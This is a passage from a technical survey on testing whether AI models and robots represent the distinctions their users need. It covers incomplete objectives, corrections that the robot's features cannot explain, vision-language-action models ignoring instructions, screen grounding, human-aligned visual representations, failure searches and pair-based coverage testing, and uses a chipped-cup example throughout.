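How much harm this does depends on how far the attributes left out of the objective can fall. In one of their examples, the designers of a recommendation system care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below 0. The best total is then 20, with each attribute at 5. If the objective includes only revenue and quality, the system raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers the others to 0, for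 a total of 14.1. Starting from the best state, this would be a loss of almost a third. But if all four attributes started at 2, for a total of 8, the incomplete objective would still raise the total.

The second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective eventually makes things arbitrarily bad. An unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor, and for every level of value, the feasible states that reach it must form a compact set. Loosely, this second condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the guarantee fails without compactness. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimizes as far as it can. A robot told to clear the table quickly might break every cup in the house, which would be bad but limited, and a slow robot may never come close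 to breaking them all.

The paper considers two remedies. The robot can keep every attribute missing from its objective unchanged, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. Or the person can update the objective often, so that it always includes what matters most at the time. Frequent updating guarantees an improvement only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the rate of updates.

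Both remedies require the robot to represent the relevant attributes. If it can't detect chips, it can't avoid chipping cups, and its owner can't usefully add chips to its objective.

### Noticing that a correction doesn't fit

A robot may be able to notice that it is missing something, even if it can't tell what. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, tested this with a robot arm that carried a cup to a table. In the tests where people demonstrated the task, the robot considered three features of a path: how efficient it was, how far the cup was from the table and how close it came to a laptop. The robot assumes that people prefer paths with a low cost θ·Φ(x), where Φ(x) lists the features of path x and θ holds their weights, scaled to length 1. It predicts that a person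 will choose path x with probability

P(x | θ, β) ∝ e^(−β θ·Φ(x))

The person nearly always picks low-cost paths if β is large and chooses at random if β is 0. Earlier methods fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues' robot estimates it along with the weights θ. When no choice of θ explains what the person did, low values of β become the most likely for every θ.

People can also correct the robot by pushing the arm while it moves. The robot then has to work faster, so it uses an approximation:

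1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, to estimate the path the person wants.
2. It calculates how the new path differs from the planned one in the features it knows.
3. It finds the weakest push that would have produced the same features.
4. It estimates β as k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)), where u is the actual push, u\* is the weakest one, k is the number of values that describe a push, and λ sets how much people mind making an effort.
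5. From this estimate and the change in features, it calculates the probability w that a known feature explains the push. The researchers calibrated this step on pushes whose purpose they knew.
6. It changes the weights to θ − αw(Φ_new − Φ_planned), where α sets the size of the step.

Setting w = 1 gives the usual learning rule, and with w = 0 the robot ignores the push.

Suppose the robot can represent only the cup's height, and the owner pushes with a strength of 5. If the owner wants the cup lower, the downward part of the push might be 4.9, so ‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖² is about 25 − 24 = 1. If the owner wants to turn a tilted cup upright, the downward part might be 3, which gives 25 − 9 = 16. The estimate of β is then 16 times lower, so the robot learns less from the push.

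In a study with 12 people, this method reduced unintended learning when the robot lacked the feature that people were correcting, and did no worse than the usual rule when the robot had it. Participants also noticed less unintended learning. But they didn't rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted, because when the robot ignores a push it can't explain, it still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

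The method can also fail to detect a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the robot's arm while keeping the cup away from their own bodies. Distance from the person's body wasn't one of the robot's features. From one starting position, some of the paths also stayed clear of the laptop. Given one of those paths, the robot confidently inferred that the person was trying to keep the cup away from the laptop.

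Several later methods have the robot ask for what it is missing. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets people teach a new feature by guiding the robot from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak. To teach it to avoid a laptop, for instance, a person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away. A neural network then learns a quantity that falls along each path. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for features its demonstrations covered poorly, explains in words what it is unsure about, and asks for demonstrations of that. It recovered people's preferences better than a robot that asked at random.

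Teaching a robot a distinction works only if the robot has the information it needs to make it. The arm in the correction study could compute the cup's tilt from its joint angles, so it lacked only a feature that used this information. But if a robot's vision encoder gives chipped and whole cups the same vectors, its owner can't teach it about chips by showing it cups in order from badly chipped to whole, because the network has no differences to learn from.

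### Changing the instruction but not the scene

Robots controlled by vision-language-action models usually learn by imitating recorded movements, without a list of features to inspect. Researchers test whether such a robot follows its instructions by changing the instruction and keeping the scene the same. Many of these tests build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which leading models succeed more than 90% of the time.

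In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven features of robot tasks one at a time, including the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25 percentage points on average, the second smallest drop of the seven. This relatively small drop could mean either that the models understand language well or that they ignore their instructions. When Fei and colleagues named a different object in the same scene, success fell to almost zero, and the robot still tended to go for the original object.

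Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured how well two leading models did with no instruction at all.

| LIBERO tasks | OpenVLA-OFT, with instruction | OpenVLA-OFT, without | π0.5, with instruction | π0.5, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 83.2% | 98.8% | 68.2% |
| Object | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Goal | 97.9% | 10.0% | 98.0% | 10.2% |
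| Long | 94.5% | 85.0% | 92.4% | 71.6% |

The Goal tasks all take place in one scene that allows ten goals, so a robot without instructions should pick the right goal about one time in ten. With instructions, both models succeeded about 98% of the time, so they can tell ten instructions apart when the scene doesn't reveal the task. In the other groups, the scene often reveals the task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), which covers 21,350 episodes, also finds that OpenVLA-OFT ignores the instruction where the layout predicts the task. Training data encourages this behavior. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

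Some of the failures look like memorized routines. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with random letters, and the robot made almost the same movement. When they put alphabet soup in place of the dressing, the robot picked up the soup, and when they left the spot empty, it grasped at the air. These are individual examples, but the researchers also measured the effect of moving objects away from their usual positions. The success rates of two models, OpenVLA and π0, dropped to zero beyond a shift of 0.2 units in the simulator. The newer π0.5 still worked with shifts of up to about 0.4. Better representations of the objects wouldn't be enough to stop a robot from grasping at an empty spot, because it isn't confusing two objects.

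A robot that repeats an old task instead of following a new instruction may still be able to find the object the instruction names. Fang and colleagues gave robots new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. The π0.5 model touched the named object in 30.8% of trials and completed the new task in 13.2%, but it completed the old task in 60.9%. On one group of these tasks, the researchers then removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up in each scene. Across three models, the share of trials in which the robot touched the right object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%. A robot that only replayed a memorized movement wouldn't have improved, so memorization doesn't fully explain the failures. Part of the gain may come from having fewer wrong objects to choose from, but the improvement suggests that the models could often find the named object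 and went to the habitual one instead when it was present.

The problem also occurs on physical robots. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction in each of six real scenes to name a different visible object. The robots still went for the old object in 80.8% of trials with π0.5 and 94.2% with GR00T N1.7. Probes could identify the newly named object almost perfectly from the models' internal vectors, but these were the vectors for the words of the instruction, which included the object's name. The probes therefore show that the models kept the word, but not whether they connected it to the right part of the picture.

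In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that connection in world action models, which learn to predict video as well as movements. They used a probe to predict, from the vector for an image patch, whether the patch belonged to the object named in the instruction. In a model that didn't follow instructions, the probe's accuracy averaged 51.5% across layers, where guessing gives 50%. After the model was trained on scenes that each came with several instructions, the average was 77.5%.

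A direct intervention showed that even the weak signal could matter. Suppose a scene contains objects A and B, and the robot habitually picks up B. Let Δ_A be A's patch vectors minus B's when the instruction names A, and Δ_B the same difference when it names B. The objects' appearance and the robot's habit affect both differences equally, so they cancel in

I = (Δ_A − Δ_B) / 2

An instruction still leaves a mark on the object it names. Ji and colleagues strengthened this mark on the right object without retraining the model. On tasks that involved picking up a different object, the robot then touched the right one in 80.0% of trials, up from 7.0%, and completed 53.0% of the tasks, up from 3.8%.

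This is good evidence that the model represented the distinction but didn't use it, because the later stages respond to the mark once it is strong enough. However, the researchers had to know which patches showed the right object, and finding that object is part of the robot's task. Their other method doesn't need that information when the robot is in use. It rewards the model during training for making the named object easy for a linear probe to find, which raised one model's success on Fang and colleagues' tests from 5.1% to 65.1%.

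The objects in these tests, such as soup and salad dressing, are easy to tell apart. If a robot picks up the same cup whether its owner asks for the chipped one or the whole one, it may have the same habit of ignoring instructions, or it may have lost the distinction between chipped and whole cups. Training it to follow instructions would help only in the first case.

### Finding the right button

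An agent that operates a computer has to find the icon or other element an instruction refers to before it can click on it. Researchers test this ability, called screen grounding, by giving a model a screenshot and an instruction and checking whether it picks out the right region. *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025) describes the main tests. ScreenSpot has 1,272 instructions for more than 600 screenshots from phones, websites and desktop computers. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) is harder and uses high-resolution screens from 23 professional applications, including software for design, engineering and scientific analysis.

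In October 2025, *GUI-Spotlight* reported 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro for a 7-billion-parameter model that narrows down the relevant area in several steps. That was a strong result for a model of its size, but it is more than a year old and a poor guide to what the best agents can do now. Long tasks also require much higher accuracy. An agent that can't notice and undo its errors needs to be right about 98.6% of the time on each click to get through 50 clicks without a mistake even half the time.

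A wrong click alone doesn't show what caused it. Shrinking the screenshot may have erased the icon. If a model reduces a screen from 3,840 pixels wide to 1,456, a 24-pixel icon ends up about nine pixels wide, and two similar icons may become indistinguishable. The model may also have encoded the icon but given the wrong coordinates, or it may have clicked where that icon usually is.

*GUI-Spotlight* offers some evidence that small details are part of the problem. The same approach raised the score of a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 26.8% to 38.7%. But the method combined narrowing the view with extra training, so the gain could also come from better use of what the model already encoded. Giving an unchanged model a crop from the full-size screenshot would test for lost detail more cleanly. To test for a memorized position, a researcher could move the button and see whether the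 agent still clicks the old spot.

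## How do you find the distinctions worth testing?

There are 524,287 ways to split twenty cups into two groups, and the robot's owner cares about only a few of them. Nobody can test them all, so someone has to choose which ones to test. Users and experts can name some. A search through the model's vectors can find others that nobody had thought of. In a few domains, such as board games and street maps, a formal description determines which cases differ.

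### Asking people

A tester can start by asking the owner to pick pairs of cups that should go to different places and to explain why. If the owner puts a chipped cup next to a whole one of the same design, the tester has a distinction to test and something close to a minimal pair to test it with.

People tend to leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected similarity ratings and feature judgments. They estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings in the population, and that people tend to wrongly assume others share theirs. An owner with a strict idea of "chipped" may never think to explain it. Showing the owner borderline cups, such as one with a hairline crack, should reveal more than asking for a definition.

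Some distinctions are hard to put into words. Cognitive scientists therefore use the odd-one-out task, in which a person looks at three pictures and picks the one that fits least. To give a model the same test, the tester computes the inner product of the model's vectors for each pair of pictures, finds the most similar pair, and counts the remaining picture as the model's choice. Random guessing matches a person's choice a third of the time. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example with a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture.

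Standard benchmarks don't reveal this kind of mismatch. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found a correlation of only 0.099 between a model's accuracy on ImageNet, a widely used test of object recognition, and its agreement with people's odd-one-out choices. That agreement depended on the training objective but not on the number of parameters.

Google DeepMind researchers have tried to reorganize vision models to match human judgments. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, started from a dataset called THINGS, which has 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. It covers only 1,854 pictures, and large models trained directly on so few tend to memorize them and forget earlier skills. The researchers therefore worked in three steps:

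1. They froze an existing image encoder, SigLIP, and learned a transformation of its vectors, x′ = Wx + b, that made its choices more like people's. A penalty on W kept pictures that were already close together from drifting apart. Agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%. Because people disagree with each other, the highest possible figure was about 67%.
2. This "teacher" then judged ten million new triplets of ImageNet photographs. For each triplet it gave a probability for every possible choice, so the labels also recorded how unsure people would probably be.
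3. They fine-tuned other vision models, the "students", to reproduce those probabilities.

To test the students, the researchers collected new choices from 473 people, with five people judging each triplet.

| Pictures in the triplet | Students before | Students after | One person against the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% |
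| Three from the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |

Some students score higher than people because the test measures agreement with the majority choice, and a model that reliably predicts the majority will beat a person whose tastes sometimes differ from it. Fine-tuning also helped with other tasks. When the students had to learn categories from one example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. Without fine-tuning, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people less often than the fine-tuned students did, but it is no longer a current model.

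The gains were largest for broad differences, such as animals against vehicles. The models could hardly have learned anything about chips from THINGS, which has one picture per category and so contains no comparison between two cups. An earlier version of the paper, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), calls the improvement within categories surprising for much the same reason. Fine-tuning also tended to move pictures from the same category closer together, relative to other pictures, which could be a problem for an owner who needs chipped and whole cups kept apart. Agreement within categories mostly rose, so there is no sign of general damage, but someone who depends on one fine distinction should probe for it before and after fine-tuning.

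Odd-one-out choices also depend on what the person has in mind. Given an intact white cup, a chipped white cup and an intact blue cup, one person may pick the blue cup and another the chipped one. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for context. A tester can supply the context by asking "Which of these would you not drink from?", or remove the color difference by using three cups of the same design.

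An overall agreement score can also hide a missing distinction. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the similarity between two models' representations by concept instead of reporting a single number. The same approach would suit comparing models with people, since a model could match human choices about nearly everything and still ignore chips.

### Comparing confusions with an expert hierarchy

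Experts in some fields have already organized their distinctions into a hierarchy. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) uses such hierarchies to judge which of a model's confusions matter.

Suppose a model sorts cups into chipped, cracked, stained and clean, and the owner wants to discard only the chipped and cracked ones. For one photograph, the model gives "chipped" and "cracked" a probability of 50% each. For another, it gives "chipped" and "stained" 50% each. The model is equally unsure both times, with an entropy of 1 bit. The difference appears when the probabilities are added up within the owner's two groups, "discard" and "keep". The first photograph gets 100% for "discard", so the entropy drops to 0. The second gets 50% for each group, so the entropy stays at 1 bit, and the owner could end up keeping a chipped cup.

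Boggust and colleagues define abstraction match as the average drop in entropy from one level of the hierarchy to the next. They also measure how often a model divides its probability between two particular concepts, which gives testers a ranked list of pairs to examine. The list can include pairs that few people would think to test. When three language-model researchers used the method on models that predict people's occupations, one was surprised that a model often confused "lawyer" and "painter."

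The method also shows how serious a classifier's mistakes are. Boggust and colleagues applied it to a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny pictures in 100 classes that belong to 20 broader groups. In nearly half of its decisions, the classifier settled on a single class or, failing that, a single broader group, but these cases made up only 18% of its mistakes. Half of the mistakes came from pictures where it spread its probability over four or more unrelated concepts.

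Sometimes the hierarchy doesn't suit the task. The classifier confused sharks with whales, which CIFAR-100 puts in different groups because one is a fish and the other a mammal. They look much alike in a picture 32 pixels wide. A zoologist would need a better model or better pictures, while someone who only wants to find large sea animals could change the hierarchy.

Training labels can also merge cases that experts would separate. Four specialists in medical coding used the same tool on a dataset of hospital notes. They found that "other" and "unspecified" codes appeared together too often, and worried that a model trained on the notes might never learn to distinguish the diseases those codes cover.

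A hierarchy can only help with distinctions it contains, though. CIFAR-100, for example, has a class for cups but no subclass for chipped cups. The method also relies on the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, so it reveals little when the model is confident. As Boggust and colleagues point out, a shared hierarchy records collective knowledge, which individual experts may partly disagree with.

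### When users disagree about the boundary

For some distinctions, there is no agreed answer to test against. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared three pairs of concepts, from one that any reader could tell apart to one that people argue about. They took 100 sentences for each concept, ran them through two language models, and averaged the final-layer vectors for each sentence. They then calculated

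separation = distance between concepts / average distance within a concept

A value of 1 means that two sentences about different concepts are no further apart than two about the same one.

| Concepts | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.41 | 1.49 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.36 | 1.51 |
| Hate speech and other tweets | 1.01 | 1.01 |

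BERT separated the two branches of computer science slightly better than it separated computer science from Shakespeare. So as concepts get harder for people to tell apart, the figures show something closer to a sudden drop in separation than the gradual loss the paper describes.

Two groups can have the same average but be spread out differently, so the researchers also compared the groups' covariance matrices. For the hate speech pair, the difference was about a third as large as for the academic pairs. It was barely significant in GPT-OSS (p = 0.025) and not significant in BERT (p = 0.13). Preceding each tweet with an instruction to classify it didn't help, although this can change how both models represent the words that follow. The researchers tried only one instruction per pair.

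The models may still represent the distinction despite the lack of separation. Suppose each vector has 1,000 numbers. The first is +1 for hate speech and −1 for everything else, and the other 999 vary at random around 0 with a variance of 1. The average squared distance between two vectors is 1,998 within a group and 2,002 between groups, so the separation is √(2,002/1,998), or about 1.001. But a linear probe that uses only the first number would never make a mistake. Ponde and colleagues also note that a lack of separation doesn't make classification impossible.

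Other work suggests that models do encode much of this distinction. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), a linear probe on one general-purpose embedding model beat a fine-tuned version of another by about three points on one hate speech dataset, roughly matched it on a second, and did worse on two more. The models and texts differed from those Ponde and colleagues used, so the results don't contradict theirs, but they show that a linear probe can recover hate speech labels from embeddings.

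The labels may also be part of the problem. One of the three tweets that Ponde and colleagues give as examples of hate speech is a request, with a swear word, for ten good reasons to vote for Trump. Many people would call that rude but not hateful. If the labels mix insults with hatred, a model that represents both quite well could still appear to confuse them.

Developers often settle disagreements among labellers by majority vote, which hides the disagreements from anyone who later uses the data. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, and finds that 42.6% of the disagreement concerns the line between hateful and merely offensive posts. Training on the full spread of votes, or modelling each labeller separately, didn't make classifiers more accurate on these posts, but it lowered their average confidence when they were wrong,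 from 0.71 under majority labels to 0.50 in the best case. The paper concludes that the problem has to be fixed before training.

When users disagree about where to draw a line, the tester can divide the cases more finely instead of deciding who is right. Suppose Anna discards only chipped cups, while Ben also discards cups with hairline cracks. A single label, "damaged", would be wrong for one of them, but both can work with three groups: sound, cracked and chipped. If the model can separate all three, it can serve both owners, and each only has to say which groups to discard.

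This won't resolve every dispute. Two people may agree about whom a tweet attacks and how harshly, and still disagree about whether it is hateful. When groups disagree like this, the tester can keep their labels separate and test the model against each set. It also helps to have people relabel some of the cases a week later. If they often contradict themselves, the cases are hard to judge. If they are consistent but differ from each other, they draw the boundary in different places.

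### Searching for inputs that the model merges

People can only name distinctions that occur to them. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, start from the model instead. Their system, MultiMon, looks for sentences that CLIP's text encoder treats as the same although they mean different things:

1. **Find pairs.** Compare every pair of sentences in a large collection, such as image captions. Discard any pair with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more in a reference model, here the text model DistilRoBERTa. From the rest, keep the 150 pairs that CLIP finds most similar.
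2. **Name the pattern.** Show these pairs to a language model and ask what general kinds of failure they illustrate. One answer was that the encoder doesn't distinguish quantifiers such as "few", "some" and "many".
3. **Generate new cases.** Ask a language model for new pairs that fit each description, and count how many have a cosine above 0.88 in CLIP.

The third step tests whether the named pattern is real or just a plausible explanation of 150 examples. With GPT-4, MultiMon found 14 patterns, including negation, numbers and spatial relations. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs passed the threshold. GPT-4 might have learned about CLIP's weaknesses during training, so the researchers also prompted language models for patterns without showing them any pairs. That produced only 2 of the 14 patterns, and on average just 29% of the new pairs passed.

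The failures also appeared in image generators, many of which use CLIP to encode their prompts. Two of the researchers checked the generated pictures without knowing which method had produced the prompts. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20% when the search started from random pairs of captions.

A tester can also direct the search towards a particular use. When Tong and colleagues asked for cases relevant to self-driving cars, the results included a vehicle approaching a stop sign and a vehicle ignoring one. Someone testing a household robot could ask for cases about crockery, or start from real requests from owners.

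Two inputs with different meanings can get the same output without either output being wrong, although the method assumes that at least one must be. A picture of a chipped cup, for example, fits both "a cup on a table" and "a chipped cup on a table". One of the paper's own examples is "a wind turbine at rest" and "a wind turbine in motion", which may look identical in a still picture but not in a video. So a person still has to check whether the difference between two such inputs matters for the task.

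The search can also find only distinctions that the reference model separates. If DistilRoBERTa gives two sentences similar vectors, MultiMon discards the pair, however CLIP encodes it. The similarity threshold of 0.7 makes this worse. Tong and colleagues set it low to avoid near-duplicates, and say that many pairs with different meanings score higher. "A whole cup on a shelf" and "a chipped cup on a shelf" differ by one word and may well be one of those pairs. The results also depend on which sentences are searched. Captions from one source revealed problems with time but not with numbers, and captions from another did the reverse.

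The search for CLIP-blind pairs applied the same idea to images, with DINOv2 as the reference. These pairs are only candidates, since Li and colleagues found that VLMs can often tell apart images that CLIP's own scoring confuses.

A person can replace the reference model. *MAME* uses people's perceptual feedback to explore which image changes a model and a person notice. Its results suggest that the two agree better on high-level features than on low-level ones. A robot could also use a better view as the reference. For example, it could photograph each cup from across the table and again from close up, then look for pairs of cups whose distant photographs have nearly the same vectors but whose close-ups don't. This could reveal chips, stains and cracks without anyone naming them first, as long as the encoder can detect them in a close-up.

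### Using a formal description

Some domains have exact rules, which Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to work out which distinctions a model needs. They assume that the domain is a deterministic finite automaton, meaning that it has a finite number of states and that, in each state, the rules determine which steps are allowed and which state each step leads to.

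Suppose a robot puts cups on two shelves, left and right, that hold three cups each. A history is a list of steps, such as LLR for two cups on the left and then one on the right. The state is the number of cups on each shelf.

- **Compression.** LR and RL both leave one cup on each shelf. Whatever the robot may do after one, it may also do after the other, so a model should allow the same continuations.
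- **Distinction.** L leaves one cup on the left shelf and LL leaves two. At least one continuation must be allowed after one history but not after the other. Here LL is such a continuation, because it fits after L but would put a fourth cup on the shelf after LL.

Checking only the next step would miss the second difference, since the robot can put a cup on either shelf after L and after LL. Suppose each shelf can hold 100 cups, and a model ignores the history and suggests L or R at random. Neither shelf is full in 10,000 of the 10,201 possible states, so the model's next step is certain to be valid in 98% of states, even though it doesn't track how many cups are on each shelf.

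This model would pass every compression test and fail every distinction test, because it treats all histories alike. A model that memorized each history separately could do the reverse, so a tester needs both kinds of test. Both check only which continuations a model allows, so the model doesn't need to store LR and RL the same way internally.

Vafa and colleagues score distinction by recall and precision. Recall is the share of the continuations truly distinguishing two histories that the model correctly allows after one history and rejects after the other. With three places per shelf, ten continuations, such as LL, RLL and LRL, separate L from LL in this direction if we stop each one at its first forbidden step. A model that gets four of them right has a recall of 0.4. Precision is the share of the differences implied by the model that are real. For compression, any difference is an error,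 so the score is the share of pairs of histories for which the model implies no difference. Language models give almost every continuation some small probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a step as allowed only if its probability is above 1%.

They tried this on taxi routes in Manhattan, turning each journey into a sequence that starts with the origin and destination and then lists the directions, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The street network has 4,580 intersections, and the state is the taxi's current intersection together with its destination. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and one from random walks.

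| Training routes | Valid next turns | Intersection found by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models look nearly perfect on valid turns, though those figures are rounded. The first model also found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. Yet it usually failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent, and it missed most of the continuations that distinguish one place from another. A linear probe recovered the current intersection from the model's vectors 91% of the time, so the model had encoded where the taxi was but didn't use that information consistently.

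The researchers then tried to draw the map implied by the routes that the random-walk model produced. This map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a few errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

The differences between the models on the new tests mattered when the models had to handle detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with other valid turns at random, the first model completed 69% of journeys validly, down from 99%. With 10% of turns replaced, both models trained on shortest routes completed fewer than one journey in ten. The random-walk model, which had done best on the new tests, still completed nearly all its journeys.

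Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in language models that solved seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. GPT-4 is now long out of date, but the result shows that a model can score well on final answers while poorly tracking what the clues allow.

These tests need complete rules, which a kitchen doesn't have, though the rules for parts of the robot's work may be nearly complete. For example, a cup that the robot has dropped and chipped must not go back on the shelf, even if the robot has washed it since. A tester could write that rule down and check that the robot's plans differ between a history in which the cup fell and one in which it didn't. But the tests cover only the states that someone has put into the description. If the description has no state for a chipped cup, a robot could get a perfect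 score and still put every chipped cup back on the shelf.

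## How is coverage checked before deployment, and what does a pass show?

Coverage is the share of a stated list of user distinctions that a model passes. There seems to be no standard procedure for checking it. The steps below are a proposal that combines parts of existing methods from software testing, language research and safety-critical vision. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

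1. List the distinctions that users need, with the cost of each kind of error.
2. Build minimal pairs for each distinction, in the conditions where people will use the model.
3. Count a pair as passed only if the model gets both members right.
4. Change the wording of the request while keeping its meaning, and separately change the meaning.
5. Where pairs fail, examine each stage of the model to find where it loses or ignores the distinction.
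6. Choose a remedy that fits the stage, and test again on new pairs.
7. Repeat the tests whenever the model, its prompt or its camera changes.

Users, experts and automated searches can all add distinctions to the list. Each entry needs to state how bad a mistake in each direction would be, because the two are rarely equally bad. For example, a chipped cup mistaken for a whole one may cut someone's lip, while a whole cup mistaken for a chipped one is set aside and only takes up space.

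### Building and scoring the pairs

Scoring by groups of near-identical cases became common in language research around 2020. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to the test items of ten datasets, usually to change the right answer. For example, one item paired two photographs with a sentence about two similarly coloured dogs, and an edit changed "two" to "three". A model passed a group only if it got every item right. Models did much worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%. One person could produce roughly 1,000 items in about a week.

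As on MMVP, the benchmark of CLIP-blind pairs, a pair passes only if both answers are right, so guessing between two possible answers passes 25% of pairs. The same accuracy can give different pair scores, and *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) studies how the two are related in detail. Suppose a robot classifies 90% of 200 photographs correctly, so it makes 20 errors in 100 pairs. It passes 80 pairs if every error falls in a different pair, and 90 if the errors come two to a pair.

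For the cups, a pair can show a cup before and after someone chips it. If the robot will work in a dim kitchen with crowded shelves, many of the pairs should come from kitchens like that.

Pairs that differ only in something irrelevant are useful too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced *CheckList*, a method for testing language models in which testers fill in a grid. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation, and the columns are three types of test. Minimum functionality tests are simple cases with known answers. Invariance tests change something irrelevant and check that the answer stays the same. Directional tests make a change that should shift the answer in a known way. For the robot, an invariance test could change the tablecloth, which shouldn't affect where it puts a cup, and a directional test could add a chip to the cup, which should.

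A version of BERT was 91.1% accurate at judging whether two questions meant the same thing, but it failed 98% of the tests in which the questions differed only in "before" and "after", such as "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" That model is long obsolete, but newer models can also have high average accuracy and still miss a particular distinction.

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) applies invariance tests to vision models in cars and rovers. Each test starts from a picture the model handles correctly, and an image editor changes one feature that shouldn't matter. A vision-language model then describes what changed in the pictures that caused failures, and the next round tests those changes more closely. One requirement was that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within ten metres ahead in the same lane. The driving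 model broke this rule for some pictures in which only the colour of the vehicle ahead had changed, for instance to blue, green or teal, a colour that wasn't on the experts' list.

Another of their models had to find big rocks in pictures from Mars. General changes to the weather caused no failures, but dust storms did. A broad entry like "weather" can therefore pass while a particular kind of weather fails, so list entries should be specific. Generated pictures also need checking, because the editor sometimes changed the thing the requirement depended on. An editor told to replace the tablecloth under a chipped cup might also smooth out the chip.

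Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur require different sets of pictures. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) generates pictures of car interiors and steers the search towards scenes that the model gets wrong. This is a good way to find faults, but the share of failures among these scenes is a poor estimate of the failure rate in ordinary driving. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that test cases for AI systems must be statistically representative of the place where the system will work, and derives rules for when testers have done enough testing. A tester with a limited budget could search first, to improve the list, and then draw a separate representative sample for the final score.

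The test itself can be faulty. Before evaluating agents that use computers, *EnvOS* (2026) runs scripts that should succeed and scripts with deliberate defects, to check that the test distinguishes between them. For the cups, a person viewing the test pictures at full size should get nearly every pair right, and a program that sorts by colour should fail. If the colour program passes, the pairs can be told apart by something other than the chips.

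### Varying the wording and the intent

An owner won't always use the tester's words. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) measured how much a model's answers depend on what people want and how much on how they word it. They wrote 24 estimation tasks in areas such as transport and personal finance. Each had 12 versions with different intents, made by changing a key detail such as a person's income, and ten wordings, made by translating the request through several languages and back. They divided the variance of the answers into the shares due to intent, wording and everything else.

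Suppose a robot has a chipped cup in front of it and sets it aside with these invented probabilities:

| Request | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside the chipped cups | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Set aside the whole cups | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If we count "sets it aside" as 1 and "leaves it" as 0, the overall average is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25.

- **Intent.** The averages for the two requests are 0.8 and 0.2, each 0.3 from the overall average. This gives a variance of 0.3² = 0.09, or 36% of the total.
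- **Wording.** Each wording is 0.1 from the average for its request, which gives 0.1² = 0.01, or 4%.
- **Everything else.** The remaining 0.15, or 60%, comes from the robot acting differently when given the same request again.

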